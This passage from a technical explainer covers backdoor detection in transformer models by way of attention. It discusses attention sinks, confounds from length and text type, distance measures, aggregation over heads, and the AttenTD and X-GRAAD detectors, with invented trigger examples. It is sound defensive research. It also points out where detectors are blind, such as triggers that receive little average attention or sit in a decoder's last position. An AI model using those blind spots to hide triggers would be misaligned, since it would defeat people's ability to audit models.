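|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
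| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.02 | 0.15 |

The raw entropy of the sink row almost doubles in the longer text, which makes the head look less concentrated, but after the division it looks more concentrated. Since heads respond differently to length, it is safer to compare each head with its own values on clean texts of similar length.

Length also affects the average weight on the first token. In a decoder that spreads its attention evenly, this average is 0.52 for a text of four tokens and only 0.07 for 64 tokens. With a cut-off of 0.3, every text of up to nine tokens would appear to have a sink even if the head had no preference at all. Gu and colleagues found that their measure tends to fall as texts get longer, and they recommend a fixed length, such as 64 tokens, for comparisons. (Length also influences scores that compare the attention between groups of tokens, such as the prompt and the trigger.)

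Clean datasets can differ so much that a single cut-off does not work for all of them. To flag 15% of the heads in an OLMo 2 model by their average first-token weight, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a cut-off of 0.077 on MMLU (exam questions), 0.109 on WinoGrande (what pronouns refer to), and 0.265 on PIQA (everyday physical tasks). On MMLU, the flagged heads were mostly in the later layers, including one layer where more than 60% of the heads exceeded the cut-off. On PIQA, many were in early layers.

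Prompt length may explain part of this. In the paper's accuracy tests, the MMLU and WinoGrande prompts contained five worked examples, while the PIQA prompts contained none. If the comparison used the same prompts, the PIQA texts were much shorter. A score based on the size of each head's output relative to the other heads in its layer was far more stable, with cut-offs between 0.435 and 0.473.

### Topic, language and unusual text

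At a fixed length, the kind of text seems to matter little for the overall number of sinks. Gu and colleagues compared 17 sources, including program code, mathematics, chat logs, emails and the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, and got similar shares for all of them. But this measure could hide considerable differences between texts, because it counts only how many heads exceed a cut-off, and nearly all of Llama 3 8B's heads already exceed it on ordinary text.

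Text that isn't natural language has a larger effect. The table gives the percentage of heads with a first-token sink in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 70 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 92 | 90 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99 | 91 | 0 |

Random tokens, an extreme version of text full of rare words, product codes and misspellings, weakened the sinks moderately in Mistral and only slightly in Llama 2. Repetition removed the first-token sinks entirely in three of the four models. These three represent position only through the distance between tokens, so every copy of a repeated token gets the same vector as the first, and attention spreads across all the copies. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, and its sink depends on the vector for position one. When Gu and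 colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions in repeated-token inputs, the share of heads with a sink on the first token dropped from 62% to 1%, and 58% now had one on the fifth.

Few harmless documents consist entirely of one repeated token, but log files, tables and lines of dashes can have passages that are nearly so. A detector that treats the lack of a strong sink in the first column as anomalous could flag them.

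A single typo can lower the largest attention weight by splitting a word into more tokens. A common word is often one token, while its misspelling is usually two or three. If a head gives 0.60 to "great" and 0.30 to each half of "graet", the largest weight in the row halves, although the word as a whole gets the same attention. Adding up the weights on the pieces of a word avoids this problem. The largest weight can also rise if a rare string attracts attention because it is rare.

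### Heads that are active only on some inputs

Some heads respond to a particular kind of text and otherwise attend mostly to a sink token. Guo and colleagues describe a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens in code from GitHub but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia text. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but had little effect on its predictions of Wikipedia text. They also report many other heads that depend on context, usually in ways that are harder to describe.

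A head like this could cause false positives in a detector calibrated on prose, because its attention map would change completely on the first code snippet. The change would be real but harmless.

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that resembles a backdoor even more closely. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token the smallest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise. Inserting one apostrophe into a text can thus move the next token's attention from the start token, which acts as a sink, to the apostrophe. Focus drifting looks much the same in a single row of the attention matrix, and Lyu and colleagues found some drifting in clean models too. However, the apostrophe affects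 this head's attention only for the next token, whereas focus drifting requires many tokens to change their target.

### Splitting the variance of a score

Analysis of variance is the standard method for finding which sources of variation matter for a given score. We compute the score for every combination of head and input and divide its total variation into a part due to differences between heads, a part due to differences between inputs, and a remainder. We can then divide the part due to inputs into an effect of length and everything else.

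In this invented example, we measure the average attention entropy of two heads on four clean texts. Head A always spreads its attention widely. Head B is active on code but puts most of its attention on a sink token when the text is prose.

| | Short prose | Short code | Long prose | Long code | *Head mean* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | *4.0* |
| Head B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | *2.0* |
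| *Input mean* | *1.25* | *1.75* | *3.5* | *5.5* | *3.0* |

The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between the eight scores and the overall mean of 3.0, which is 36.5. It splits up as follows:

- **Heads.** Each head mean is 1.0 away from the overall mean, and each covers four scores, so the heads account for 4 × (1² + 1²) = 8.0, or 22% of the total.
- **Inputs.** The input means differ from 3.0 by 1.75, 1.25, 0.5 and 2.5, and each covers two scores. Twice the sum of the squares is 22.25, or 61%.
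- **Length, within inputs.** The short texts average 1.5 and the long ones 4.5, so each of the eight scores belongs to a group 1.5 away from the mean. This gives 8 × 1.5² = 18.0, or 49%, and leaves 4.25, or 12%, for other differences between the inputs.
- **Remainder.** What is left is 36.5 − 8.0 − 22.25 = 6.25, or 17%.

The remainder arises because the heads respond differently to the same inputs. In this case, Head B responds more strongly to code, and length affects the two heads differently. The remainder isn't measurement error, since running a model twice on the same text produces the same attention map, apart from rounding.

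Real inputs come in many lengths, so one can fit a straight line to the input means as a function of ln n and count the variation it explains as the effect of length. If the long texts in the sample are mostly code and the short ones mostly prose, this calculation can't separate the effect of length from that of text type, so the sample should include every kind of text at several lengths.

If differences between heads account for a large share of the variation, each head needs its own baseline. Length is the largest source here, so the detector should compare each input with clean texts of similar length. A large remainder is harder to handle because no single correction for all heads will remove it. The detector then needs clean examples of each kind of text for each head, or has to leave out the heads that vary most. A trigger has to stand out against the variation left after these corrections.

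### Harmless inputs for a test set

A useful test set covers the texts that the model will receive in use, including awkward ones such as code, lists, tables, log files with repeated lines, several languages, misspelt messages, and texts full of names and serial numbers. A set of film reviews, for example, would contain none of the long code on which Head B scores 5.0. Because entropy grows with ln n, lengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens are a better choice than 400, 700 and 1,000. All inputs should have the same start token and surrounding instructions as the suspect ones.

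Some of the texts should also contain harmless insertions. Ordinary words, punctuation and unfamiliar strings should each be tested at the beginning, middle and end, since a string that receives little attention in the middle may become an attention sink at the beginning. The equivalent images are ones with plain backgrounds or borders, and ones with a logo or sticker unrelated to the attack.

Researchers should report results separately for each kind of input. If code makes up 1% of a harmless test set and the detector flags all of the code and nothing else, the overall false positive rate is only 1%, even though programmers get a false alarm every time they submit code.

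## Distances between two attention distributions

A detector must measure how far a suspect row of attention weights lies from a clean one. The weights in a row are never negative and sum to 1, so the row is a probability distribution, and statisticians have many ways to compare those. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, reviewed ten of them and advised choosing with care, because different measures can give quite different results for the same distributions.

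The examples here use the row for "great" from the film-review classifier. The clean sentence has no column for the inserted word, so for now we add one with a weight of zero.

| Row for "great" | inserted word | the | film | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| with "truly" | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| with "cf" | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

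### Total variation

Write p for one row and q for the other. Their total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

Between the clean row and the "cf" row, the differences are 0.70, 0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.45. The distance is half their sum of 1.40, or 0.70. This is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one row into the other. It is 0 for identical rows and 1 when no token receives attention in both, and the order of the two rows doesn't matter. The distance is still defined when some weights are zero. Changes in tiny weights have little effect on it, since a weight that grows tenfold from 0.001 to 0.01 changes the distance by less than 0.01.

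For "truly", the total variation distance is 0.20, which is the weight on the new word. The distance for "cf" also equals the weight on the new word, because every original word lost weight and the new word gained all of it. In such cases, total variation equals the new word's weight, however the losses are divided among the other words.

Total variation is also the same whether a given gain in attention falls on one token or is spread over several. Gibbs and Su compare each of two distributions with the uniform distribution over ten points. The first has 0.6 on one point and 0.1 on each of four others, and the second has 0.2 on each of five points. Both are at a total variation of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, though only the first has the single peak one might expect from a trigger.

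### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is based on ratios instead of differences:

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The KL divergence distinguishes Gibbs and Su's two distributions: it is 1.075 for the peaked one and 0.693 for the other. From the clean row to the "cf" row, it is 0.1 ln 2 + 0.2 ln 4 + 0.1 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 4 = 1.248 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The inserted word adds nothing to the sum because a term with pⱼ = 0 counts as zero.

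In the other direction, from poisoned to clean, the sum contains 0.70 ln(0.70/0), which is infinite. It would be infinite even if the inserted word had a weight of only 0.001. KL divergence is therefore not symmetric and has no upper limit. Each term is multiplied by the weight in the first row, so KL from clean to poisoned mostly reflects tokens that normally receive attention and have lost it. KL from poisoned to clean mostly reflects tokens that receive attention now but normally don't. This second direction is more relevant to studying a trigger, but its value here is infinite.

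The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing both rows with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The average has weight wherever either row does, so JS is always defined, as Lee points out in *Measures of Distributional Similarity*. For "cf", the average row is (0.35, 0.075, 0.125, 0.075, 0.375). The two KL terms are 0.434 and 0.261, so JS, which is half their sum, is 0.347 nats. JS is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the length of the text.

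*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) uses JS for attention and total variation for the model's outputs, and gives this same upper limit. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (2019) gives the range as 0 to 1, which is correct for base-2 logarithms. The base changes the score ("cf" scores 0.50 in base 2), so a cut-off from another paper applies only if it uses the same base.

The formula also needs checking, because *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* uses the name Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence for a different measure, the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. This measure compares the two rows directly instead of comparing each with their average, as JS does, and it has no upper limit. Between the "truly" and "cf" rows it equals 0.583, while the true JS is 0.138. The paper's formula also sums over the rows of a map instead of averaging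 them, which gives longer sentences higher scores.

### Hellinger distance, cosine similarity and the Frobenius norm

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the weights:

H(p, q) = √(½ Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)²)

The Hellinger distance is symmetric, runs from 0 to 1 and is defined even when some weights are zero. Gibbs and Su leave the factor of ½ out of the formula, which makes the maximum √2, and some authors report the square of the distance. The square roots make changes in small weights count for more, so a rise from 0 to 0.01 adds as much to the sum as a rise from 0.36 to 0.49. This helps if a trigger has a faint effect on many tokens, but in a long text the distance also picks up harmless fluctuations in hundreds of tiny weights.

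Cosine similarity measures whether two rows have the same proportions:

cos(p, q) = Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ / (√Σⱼ pⱼ² · √Σⱼ qⱼ²)

Cosine similarity is symmetric. It is 1 for identical rows and 0 for rows with no token in common. Zero weights cause no problems, but the largest weights dominate the result. Suppose two rows each give 0.90 to an attention sink and the remaining 0.10 to one other token, a different one in each row. Their cosine similarity is 0.988, almost the value for identical rows, although they have only the sink in common. Their total variation distance is only 0.10, the most it can be when two rows share 0.90 of their weight. Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare one head with another, as in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*.

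The Frobenius norm of the difference between two whole maps A and B is

‖A − B‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²)

For a single row, the Frobenius distance is the Euclidean distance, with a maximum of √2. It is symmetric and remains defined when some attention weights are zero. Because it squares the differences, it gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones. If 0.50 of a row's attention moves from one token to another, the distance is 0.707. If the same amount spreads evenly over 50 tokens that had none, the distance is 0.505, while total variation is 0.50 in both cases. For maps with n rows, the maximum grows to √(2n), so distances for texts of different lengths are comparable only after dividing by √n.

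Lee compared several of these measures for identifying similar nouns from the verbs they occur with in newspaper text. Of the seven measures tested, Euclidean distance did worst, cosine similarity was in the middle, and JS and the sum of absolute differences (twice the total variation) were among the best. The verb distributions were full of zeros, unlike attention rows, so these results are weak evidence about attention.

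### Wasserstein distance

If we shuffle the columns of both rows in the same way, none of the measures so far changes. The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, does depend on where tokens stand. It is the lowest possible cost of turning one row into the other, when moving a weight costs its size times the number of positions it travels. For tokens in a line, this equals the sum of the differences between the running totals of the two rows:

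| | cf | the | film | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean, running total | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| with "cf", running total | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| *difference* | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

The differences add up to 2.30 positions. If "cf" came right before "great" and every word kept the same weight, the distance would drop to 0.95, but total variation would still be 0.70. This sensitivity to position is often unhelpful for text, because a trigger is just as suspicious when it is next to the word it takes attention from.

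Wasserstein distance is symmetric, allows zero weights and, for a row of n tokens, ranges from 0 to n − 1. Moving a tiny weight adds little to the distance unless it moves far. The general bounds in Gibbs and Su imply that the distance always lies between total variation (TV) and (n − 1) × TV. If we treat every pair of different tokens as one step apart, the distance equals TV, as *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also states.

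Position matters more in images, where shifting attention to the neighbouring patch is usually a small change. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) compared eight measures for judging predictions of where people look in a picture. Only earth mover's distance accounted for how far a wrong prediction was from the right place.

In *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026) used Wasserstein distance to detect hallucinated German–English translations. They compared the model's attention to the German original with either a uniform distribution or the attention in correct translations of similar length. The choice of reference greatly affected detection, and the better choice depended on the type of hallucination. They scored each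 method by the probability that it ranks a random bad translation above a random correct one, where guessing gives 0.5. For translations with no support in the original, the uniform distribution scored 0.937 and the correct translations 0.801. For translations that repeated themselves, the uniform distribution scored only 0.568, compared with 0.790 for the correct translations.

Here are all the measures on the two invented rows, each compared with the clean row:

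| Measure | Possible values, 5 tokens | "truly" | "cf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| KL, clean to poisoned or "truly" | 0 to infinity | 0.223 | 1.248 |
| KL, the other direction | 0 to infinity | infinite | infinite |
| JS, in nats | 0 to 0.693 | 0.075 | 0.347 |
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | 0.325 | 0.677 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 (same) to 0 | 0.933 | 0.235 |
| Frobenius | 0 to 1.414 | 0.238 | 0.849 |
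| Wasserstein, in positions | 0 to 4 | 0.64 | 2.30 |

The "cf" score is 4.6 times the "truly" score with JS and 2.1 times with Hellinger. The larger ratio alone doesn't make JS the better detector, because detection also depends on how much each score varies across harmless inputs.

### Aligning tokens after an insertion

These figures compare each word's weight in one row with the same word's weight in the other. A program that compares the rows entry by entry would pair weights by position, even though the insertion has moved every later word one place to the right. The table shows total variation from the clean row with this method and two others.

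| Alignment | "truly" | "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| By position, with the zero at the end of the clean row | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| By word, with the zero in the inserted word's column | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| By word, with the insertion deleted and the row rescaled | 0 | 0.13 |

Aligning the distributions by position makes the harmless word look nearly as abnormal as the trigger, mostly because the large weight on "great" has moved to a different column.

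To delete the insertion, we drop its column and divide the other weights by their sum. In the "cf" row, the remaining weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15 add up to 0.30. After division they become 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.50, and the distance from the clean row falls from 0.70 to 0.13. The "truly" row becomes identical to the clean row. Deletion corrects for the attention that any inserted word draws away from the other words, but it also removes the trigger's most striking feature, which is how much attention it received.

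KL divergence from clean to poisoned splits neatly into these two effects. If the insertion has attention mass M,

KL(clean‖poisoned) = −ln(1 − M) + KL(clean‖poisoned, rescaled)

For "cf" this is 1.204 + 0.044 = 1.248, so nearly all of the divergence comes from attention to the trigger and the rest from changes among the original words. For "truly" it is 0.223 + 0.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* used deletion to test how language models react to instructions. It put a request, such as one to translate the sentence into German, before ordinary sentences, then kept only the attention within the original sentence and rescaled the rows. The control was a prefix of five random words. In models trained to follow instructions, the request changed attention more and more in the deeper layers, and the random words did not have this effect. Deletion can therefore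 show that an insertion changes how the other words attend to each other, but it cannot detect a trigger that only absorbs attention.

If we use a harmless insertion as the reference, "truly" and "cf" can share a column, so we don't have to add a zero or delete an entry. The total variation between the two rows is 0.50, and KL is finite in both directions, at 0.597 from "cf" to "truly" and 0.569 from "truly" to "cf".

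When a word is split into several tokens, those tokens need to be merged before computing a distance. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* sums the tokens' columns and averages their rows, so that each row still sums to 1. Merging columns can lower total variation, KL, JS and Hellinger distance but never raise them, so the same words should be merged in the clean and suspect maps.

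The words in a sentence and its paraphrase have no obvious one-to-one match. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) aligns sentences of different lengths by moving weight between words, and penalizes each move according to how far apart the words' vectors are. The same approach could align attention rows, but the resulting distance would mix differences in meaning with differences in attention.

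### What smoothing does to KL divergence

The zeros that make KL infinite come mostly from alignment, because the softmax gives every visible token a positive weight and masked entries are zero in both maps. Very small weights can also round to zero.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small constant ε. The table gives the KL divergence from each row with an insertion to the clean row, after setting the clean row's empty column to ε and multiplying its other weights by 1 − ε.

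| ε | "truly" | "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 2.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 4.24 |
| 0.000001 | 2.26 | 9.07 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.71 | 24.63 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε raises the score for "cf" by 0.70 × ln 10, or about 1.61. For very small ε, the score is roughly the attention mass on the insertion times a constant that the researcher chose. The harmless word scores higher with the smallest ε than the trigger does with an ε of 0.001, so readers can't interpret a KL cut-off unless the paper also reports ε.

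Bylinskii and colleagues used the smallest value in the table. They scored a uniform map and a map of where people had looked in a different picture, both poor predictions of where people look. The second map scored better on five of the eight measures, but its KL was worse, at 6.12 against 2.09 for the uniform map, because it had near-zero values in places where people did look.

Lee's skew divergence instead mixes a little of the suspect row into the reference. If the reference is 99% clean row and 1% suspect row, the score is 2.88 for "cf" and 0.74 for "truly". The 1% is still an arbitrary choice, but it limits the score to at most ln 100, or 4.61.

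### Combining rows, heads and layers

A 200-token text produces 204,800 attention rows in a model with 1,024 heads, and a detector usually has to combine the distances for all those rows into one score.

Averaging over rows can hide a trigger near the end of a text. In a decoder, tokens before the trigger can't attend to it, so their rows stay the same. If somebody inserts a trigger before the last 10 tokens of a 200-token text, and each of those 10 rows shifts by 0.70, the average shift over the 200 original rows is only 0.035. When we test a known candidate trigger, we can average over only the rows after it.

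The distance can depend on whether we average over heads before or after measuring it. Suppose the trigger makes one head move 0.30 of its attention from "film" to "great" and makes another move the same amount from "great" to "film". The distance is zero if we average the two heads' maps before comparing the clean and poisoned inputs, but 0.30 if we measure each head separately and then average the distances. Onyshchuk and colleagues average the heads first, as does *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, so changes that cancel across heads don't affect their scores.

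Averaging the distances across heads dilutes a large change in a single head. If a trigger shifts one head in 1,024 by 0.70 and the rest by 0.02, the mean is (0.70 + 1,023 × 0.02)/1,024, or about 0.021, compared with 0.020 if that head had also shifted by 0.02. Taking the maximum, or the mean of the k largest distances (top-k), reduces this dilution. However, the maximum would be higher for a harmless word that strongly affects one head than for a trigger that moderately affects many.

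| What happens | Mean | Maximum | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless word: one head shifts by 0.40, the rest by 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.058 |
| Trigger A: one head shifts by 0.70, the rest by 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.70 | 0.088 |
| Trigger B: 100 heads shift by 0.20, the rest by 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

The mean barely separates trigger A from the harmless word, and the maximum is lower for trigger B than for the harmless word. The top-10 score is higher for both triggers than for the harmless word, though only narrowly for trigger A. The harmless word's 0.40 might come from a head that always reacts to an apostrophe. If so, comparing each head with its own clean history would help more than any choice of k. Taking the maximum over 1,024 heads also makes a high value by chance more likely, which the cut-off must allow for.

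Real triggers seem to produce both patterns. *DetectViT* (2026), a study of backdoors in vision transformers, reports that a conspicuous trigger draws the attention of all heads to the same small region, while a faint one affects some heads much more than others. Averaging over heads would preserve the effect of a conspicuous trigger but weaken that of a faint one. In language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over every head in layers 12 to 19 of a backdoored Llama model, and the trigger's pattern was still clearly visible.

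Lyu found that triggers stood out far more in the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention than in the average over all heads. But tokens in clean text also received more weight in those heads, averaging 0.071 compared with about 0.04 over all heads, in both backdoored and clean models. A top-k score on a suspect input should therefore be compared with a top-k score on clean inputs.

Averaging over layers can mix good evidence with bad because layers differ so much. Onyshchuk and colleagues tested how well each of their model's six layers detected translations with no support in the original, using the attention's distance from an even spread. The third layer scored 0.946 and the first only 0.584. On repetitive translations, the last layer scored 0.374, worse than guessing, because its attention is highly concentrated whether or not the translation is good. An earlier version of the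 method used only that layer. Layers should therefore be chosen on one set of examples and tested on another.

### Which distance answers which question

| Question | Distance | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How much attention moved? | Total variation | Often equals the attention mass on the inserted word |
| Did the original words' shares change relative to each other? | Total variation after deletion and rescaling | Leaves out attention to the trigger itself |
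| Did tokens that normally receive attention lose it? | KL, clean to suspect | Has no upper limit |
| Did a token that normally receives almost none gain some? | KL, suspect to clean | Depends on ε if the clean weight is zero |
| How different are the rows, on a fixed scale and without smoothing? | JS | The maximum depends on the base of the logarithm |
| Did many small weights change? | Hellinger | Picks up noise in long texts |
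| How far across the text or image did attention move? | Wasserstein | Depends on where the trigger stands |
| Do two rows or maps have the same overall shape? | Cosine similarity | A shared sink can hide every other difference |
| Did a few weights change a lot? | Frobenius | Grows with the number of rows |

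## Attention drawn to a single token

Distances such as total variation compare whole rows, but many backdoor detectors look for a single token that suddenly attracts most of a head's attention. The idea comes from Lyu and colleagues' work on focus drifting, for which they trained 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers, about half of them backdoored.

### Focused heads and drifting

Drifting starts from a focused head, one in which many tokens share the same main target. For a sentence of n tokens and a target t, the condition is

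(1/n) Σᵢ 1[argmaxⱼ Aᵢⱼ = t] > α

The term for row i is 1 if token i puts its largest attention weight on t and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the share of tokens that attend most to t. The head must meet this condition in more than β sentences of a test set.

Suppose that in "the film was great", every token except "film" gives its largest weight to "great". That is 0.75 of the tokens, so the head is focused on "great" if the threshold α is 0.6. When the trigger "cf" is added at the front, four of the five tokens might give their largest weight to "cf". The share for "cf" is then 0.8, so the head's focus has drifted to the trigger. If this happens in more than β sentences, the head counts as drifting.

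The table gives the percentage of models with at least one drifting head, first for backdoored models and then for clean ones. The columns group heads by what they focused on before the trigger was added. A semantic head focuses on an opinion word such as "brilliant", and a separator head focuses on punctuation or a special token.

| Dataset | Semantic heads | Separator heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
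| IMDB | 79 / 10 | 86 / 1 | 81 / 18 |
| SST-2 | 74 / 16 | 80 / 1 | 81 / 28 |
| Yelp | 82 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 89 / 12 |
| Amazon | 81 / 8 | 89 / 0 | 91 / 28 |

Separator heads best distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, but they had to meet the condition in more than 36 sentences, while the other heads had to meet it in more than 5. The stricter rule must account for some of the low rates among clean models. Still, 80–93% of the backdoored models met it, so drifting in separator heads is strong evidence of a backdoor.

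In an average backdoored IMDB model, about 70% of the heads that focused on words drifted to the trigger, compared with 29% of the separator heads. Separator heads still made up 14 of the 26 drifting heads because there are so many of them. The separator heads that drifted were all in the last few layers.

The definition considers only which token gets the most weight in each row, not by how much. A head that gives "cf" 0.26 and "great" 0.25 in most rows therefore counts as drifted, just like one that gives "cf" 0.95. In practice the weights were large. In drifting heads on IMDB, tokens gave the trigger an average weight of 0.67 if the head had focused on a separator, 0.52 if it had focused on an opinion word and 0.39 otherwise. On the short sentences of SST-2, the figures were 0.44, 0.33 and 0.19.

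### From drifting heads to a detector

AttenTD, the detector that Lyu and colleagues built on these measurements, works in three steps:

1. It tries its list of neutral words on a fixed set of 80 film-review sentences, cut to 16 tokens, and keeps those that flip 90% of the labels.
2. It ranks all the words by how far they lower the model's average confidence in the correct label, joins the top five into phrases, and adds these to the candidates.
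3. It inserts each candidate again and checks for heads whose focus drifts to it. If it finds any, it flags the model as backdoored.

For three of the four datasets, the third step used α = 0.4 and β = 15. With these values, at least 7 tokens in a 16-token text must attend most to the candidate, and this must happen in at least 16 of the 80 sentences. For SST-2, 3 tokens in each of 5 sentences were enough.

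AttenTD classified 94–97% of the models correctly, depending on the dataset. Four other detectors scored 45–73%, but three of them were designed for images and the fourth for text networks other than transformers. Labeling every model "clean" would score about 50%.

A word that flips 90% of labels is suspicious, but the third step is still necessary because many clean models also have candidates that flip labels, especially among the generated phrases (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022, *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers*). A detector that stopped after the second step would flag these models. The third step, the attention check, can clear them because a phrase may change a clean model's answer without taking over any of its heads.

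The label flips also make the attention check more reliable. On Amazon reviews, 28% of the clean models, or about 15% of all the models, had a drifting head of the "other" type. If AttenTD had flagged all of them, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 85%. It reached 97%, partly because it only examines words that have already flipped labels. Its values of α and β also differed from those behind the 28%. We can't say how much each step contributes, because neither study tested a detector that used the label flips alone.

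### Column totals and X-GRAAD

AttenTD tests models before anyone uses them. X-GRAAD, which Das and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests individual inputs while the model is running. Instead of looking for particular heads, it uses the column totals of Ā, the average of all the maps:

cₜ = Σᵢ Āᵢₜ

Since the mean of these totals is always 1, the attention score is cₜ − 1, and the full score for a token is

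score(t) = (cₜ − 1) × gₜ / ḡ

Here gₜ is the size of a gradient that measures how sensitive the output is to token t, and ḡ is the mean of gₜ over the tokens. The text's anomaly score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

With invented numbers for the film-review classifier, the calculation looks like this:

| | inserted word | the | film | was | great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cf**: column total | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
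| **cf**: gradient / mean | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| **cf**: score | **4.00** | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| **truly**: column total | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| **truly**: gradient / mean | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| **truly**: score | −0.12 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.12 | **2.08** |

The harmless sentence gets a fairly high score too, because "great" attracts attention and determines the answer, as it should in a film review. The cut-off must be between 2.08 and 4.00.

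A token that receives less than average attention always has a negative score, and a larger gradient makes the score more negative. X-GRAAD therefore can't find a trigger that controls the output while receiving little attention on average across heads. A trigger could do this if it received most of the attention in a few heads and very little in the others.

The fixed mean also helps interpret other measurements. The average weights that Lyu reports are column totals divided by n, so they must average 1/n over all the tokens of a text. The figure of about 0.04 for clean text therefore reflects only the sentence length, about 25 tokens. At that length, the trigger's average weight of 0.125 in backdoored models corresponds to a column total of 3.1. In clean models, the same word would have a total of 1.05, close to the mean of 1.

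In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, the trigger received attention of 0.89 in backdoored models and 0.21 in clean ones, while the other words received 0.077 in both. The trigger therefore stands out in a few heads even in a clean model. This is partly a selection effect, because choosing the most concentrated heads guarantees high values.

### What the gradient adds

Attention sinks have high column totals in every text, so a trigger's total of 3.1 is harder to spot than it would be if all the other totals were near 1. Suppose the separator in a 25-token review has a total of 8. Using attention alone, its score is 7 and the trigger's is 2.1, so the detector picks the separator. If the separator's gradient is a fifth of the average and the trigger's is four times the average, weighting the scores by gradient changes them to 1.4 and 8.4, and the detector picks the trigger.

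Das and colleagues tested the attention and gradient parts of X-GRAAD's score separately on news articles, with three models and two attacks. In all six combinations, fewer attacks succeeded with the full score than with either part alone. X-GRAAD's results therefore do not measure how well column totals work by themselves.

When X-GRAAD flags a text, it changes one or two characters of the most suspicious words and classifies the text again. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on a BERT model trained on SST-2, before and after the defence.

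| Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "cf", with correct labels in the training data | 100% | 1.2% |
| "the silver quill" | 100% | 1.2% |
| "a crimson echo" | 100% | 5.8% |
| "james bond" | 83% | 2.2% |

In the main experiments, which covered three attacks on three datasets, no attack on BERT succeeded after the defence. Results were worse for some other models. On DeBERTa, 48.5% of the attacks that inserted words into news articles still succeeded. On ALBERT, one attack on SST-2 still succeeded 20% of the time, and accuracy on clean reviews was only 81.5%. ALBERT uses the same attention block in every layer, which Das and colleagues say makes its scores lower and less spread out.

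These success rates measure detection and repair together. The defence can fail by not flagging the text, or by flagging it and then changing the wrong word. A low rate after the defence also doesn't measure how many clean texts the defence flagged.

### Why the score needs adjusting for decoders

BERT and the other models in these experiments are encoders. In a decoder, the causal mask distorts the score by raising the column totals of early tokens. The table shows by how much when attention is even over 10 tokens.

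| Position | Column total, even attention | Attention score | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.93 | +1.93 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.93 | +0.93 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 1 |

A harmless first word thus gets a score of 1.93, higher than the 1.6 that "cf" gets in the invented example. The last token can't get a positive score, because only the last row can attend to it and the attention it receives can't total more than 1. X-GRAAD, if applied unchanged to a decoder, would raise false alarms at the start of a text and miss every trigger in the last position.

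Dividing each column total by its expected value under uniform attention would remove this slope, but not the effect of an attention sink on the first token. Harmless words in the same position are therefore still a better reference. A token in the final position remains difficult to assess because only one row contributes to its column total.

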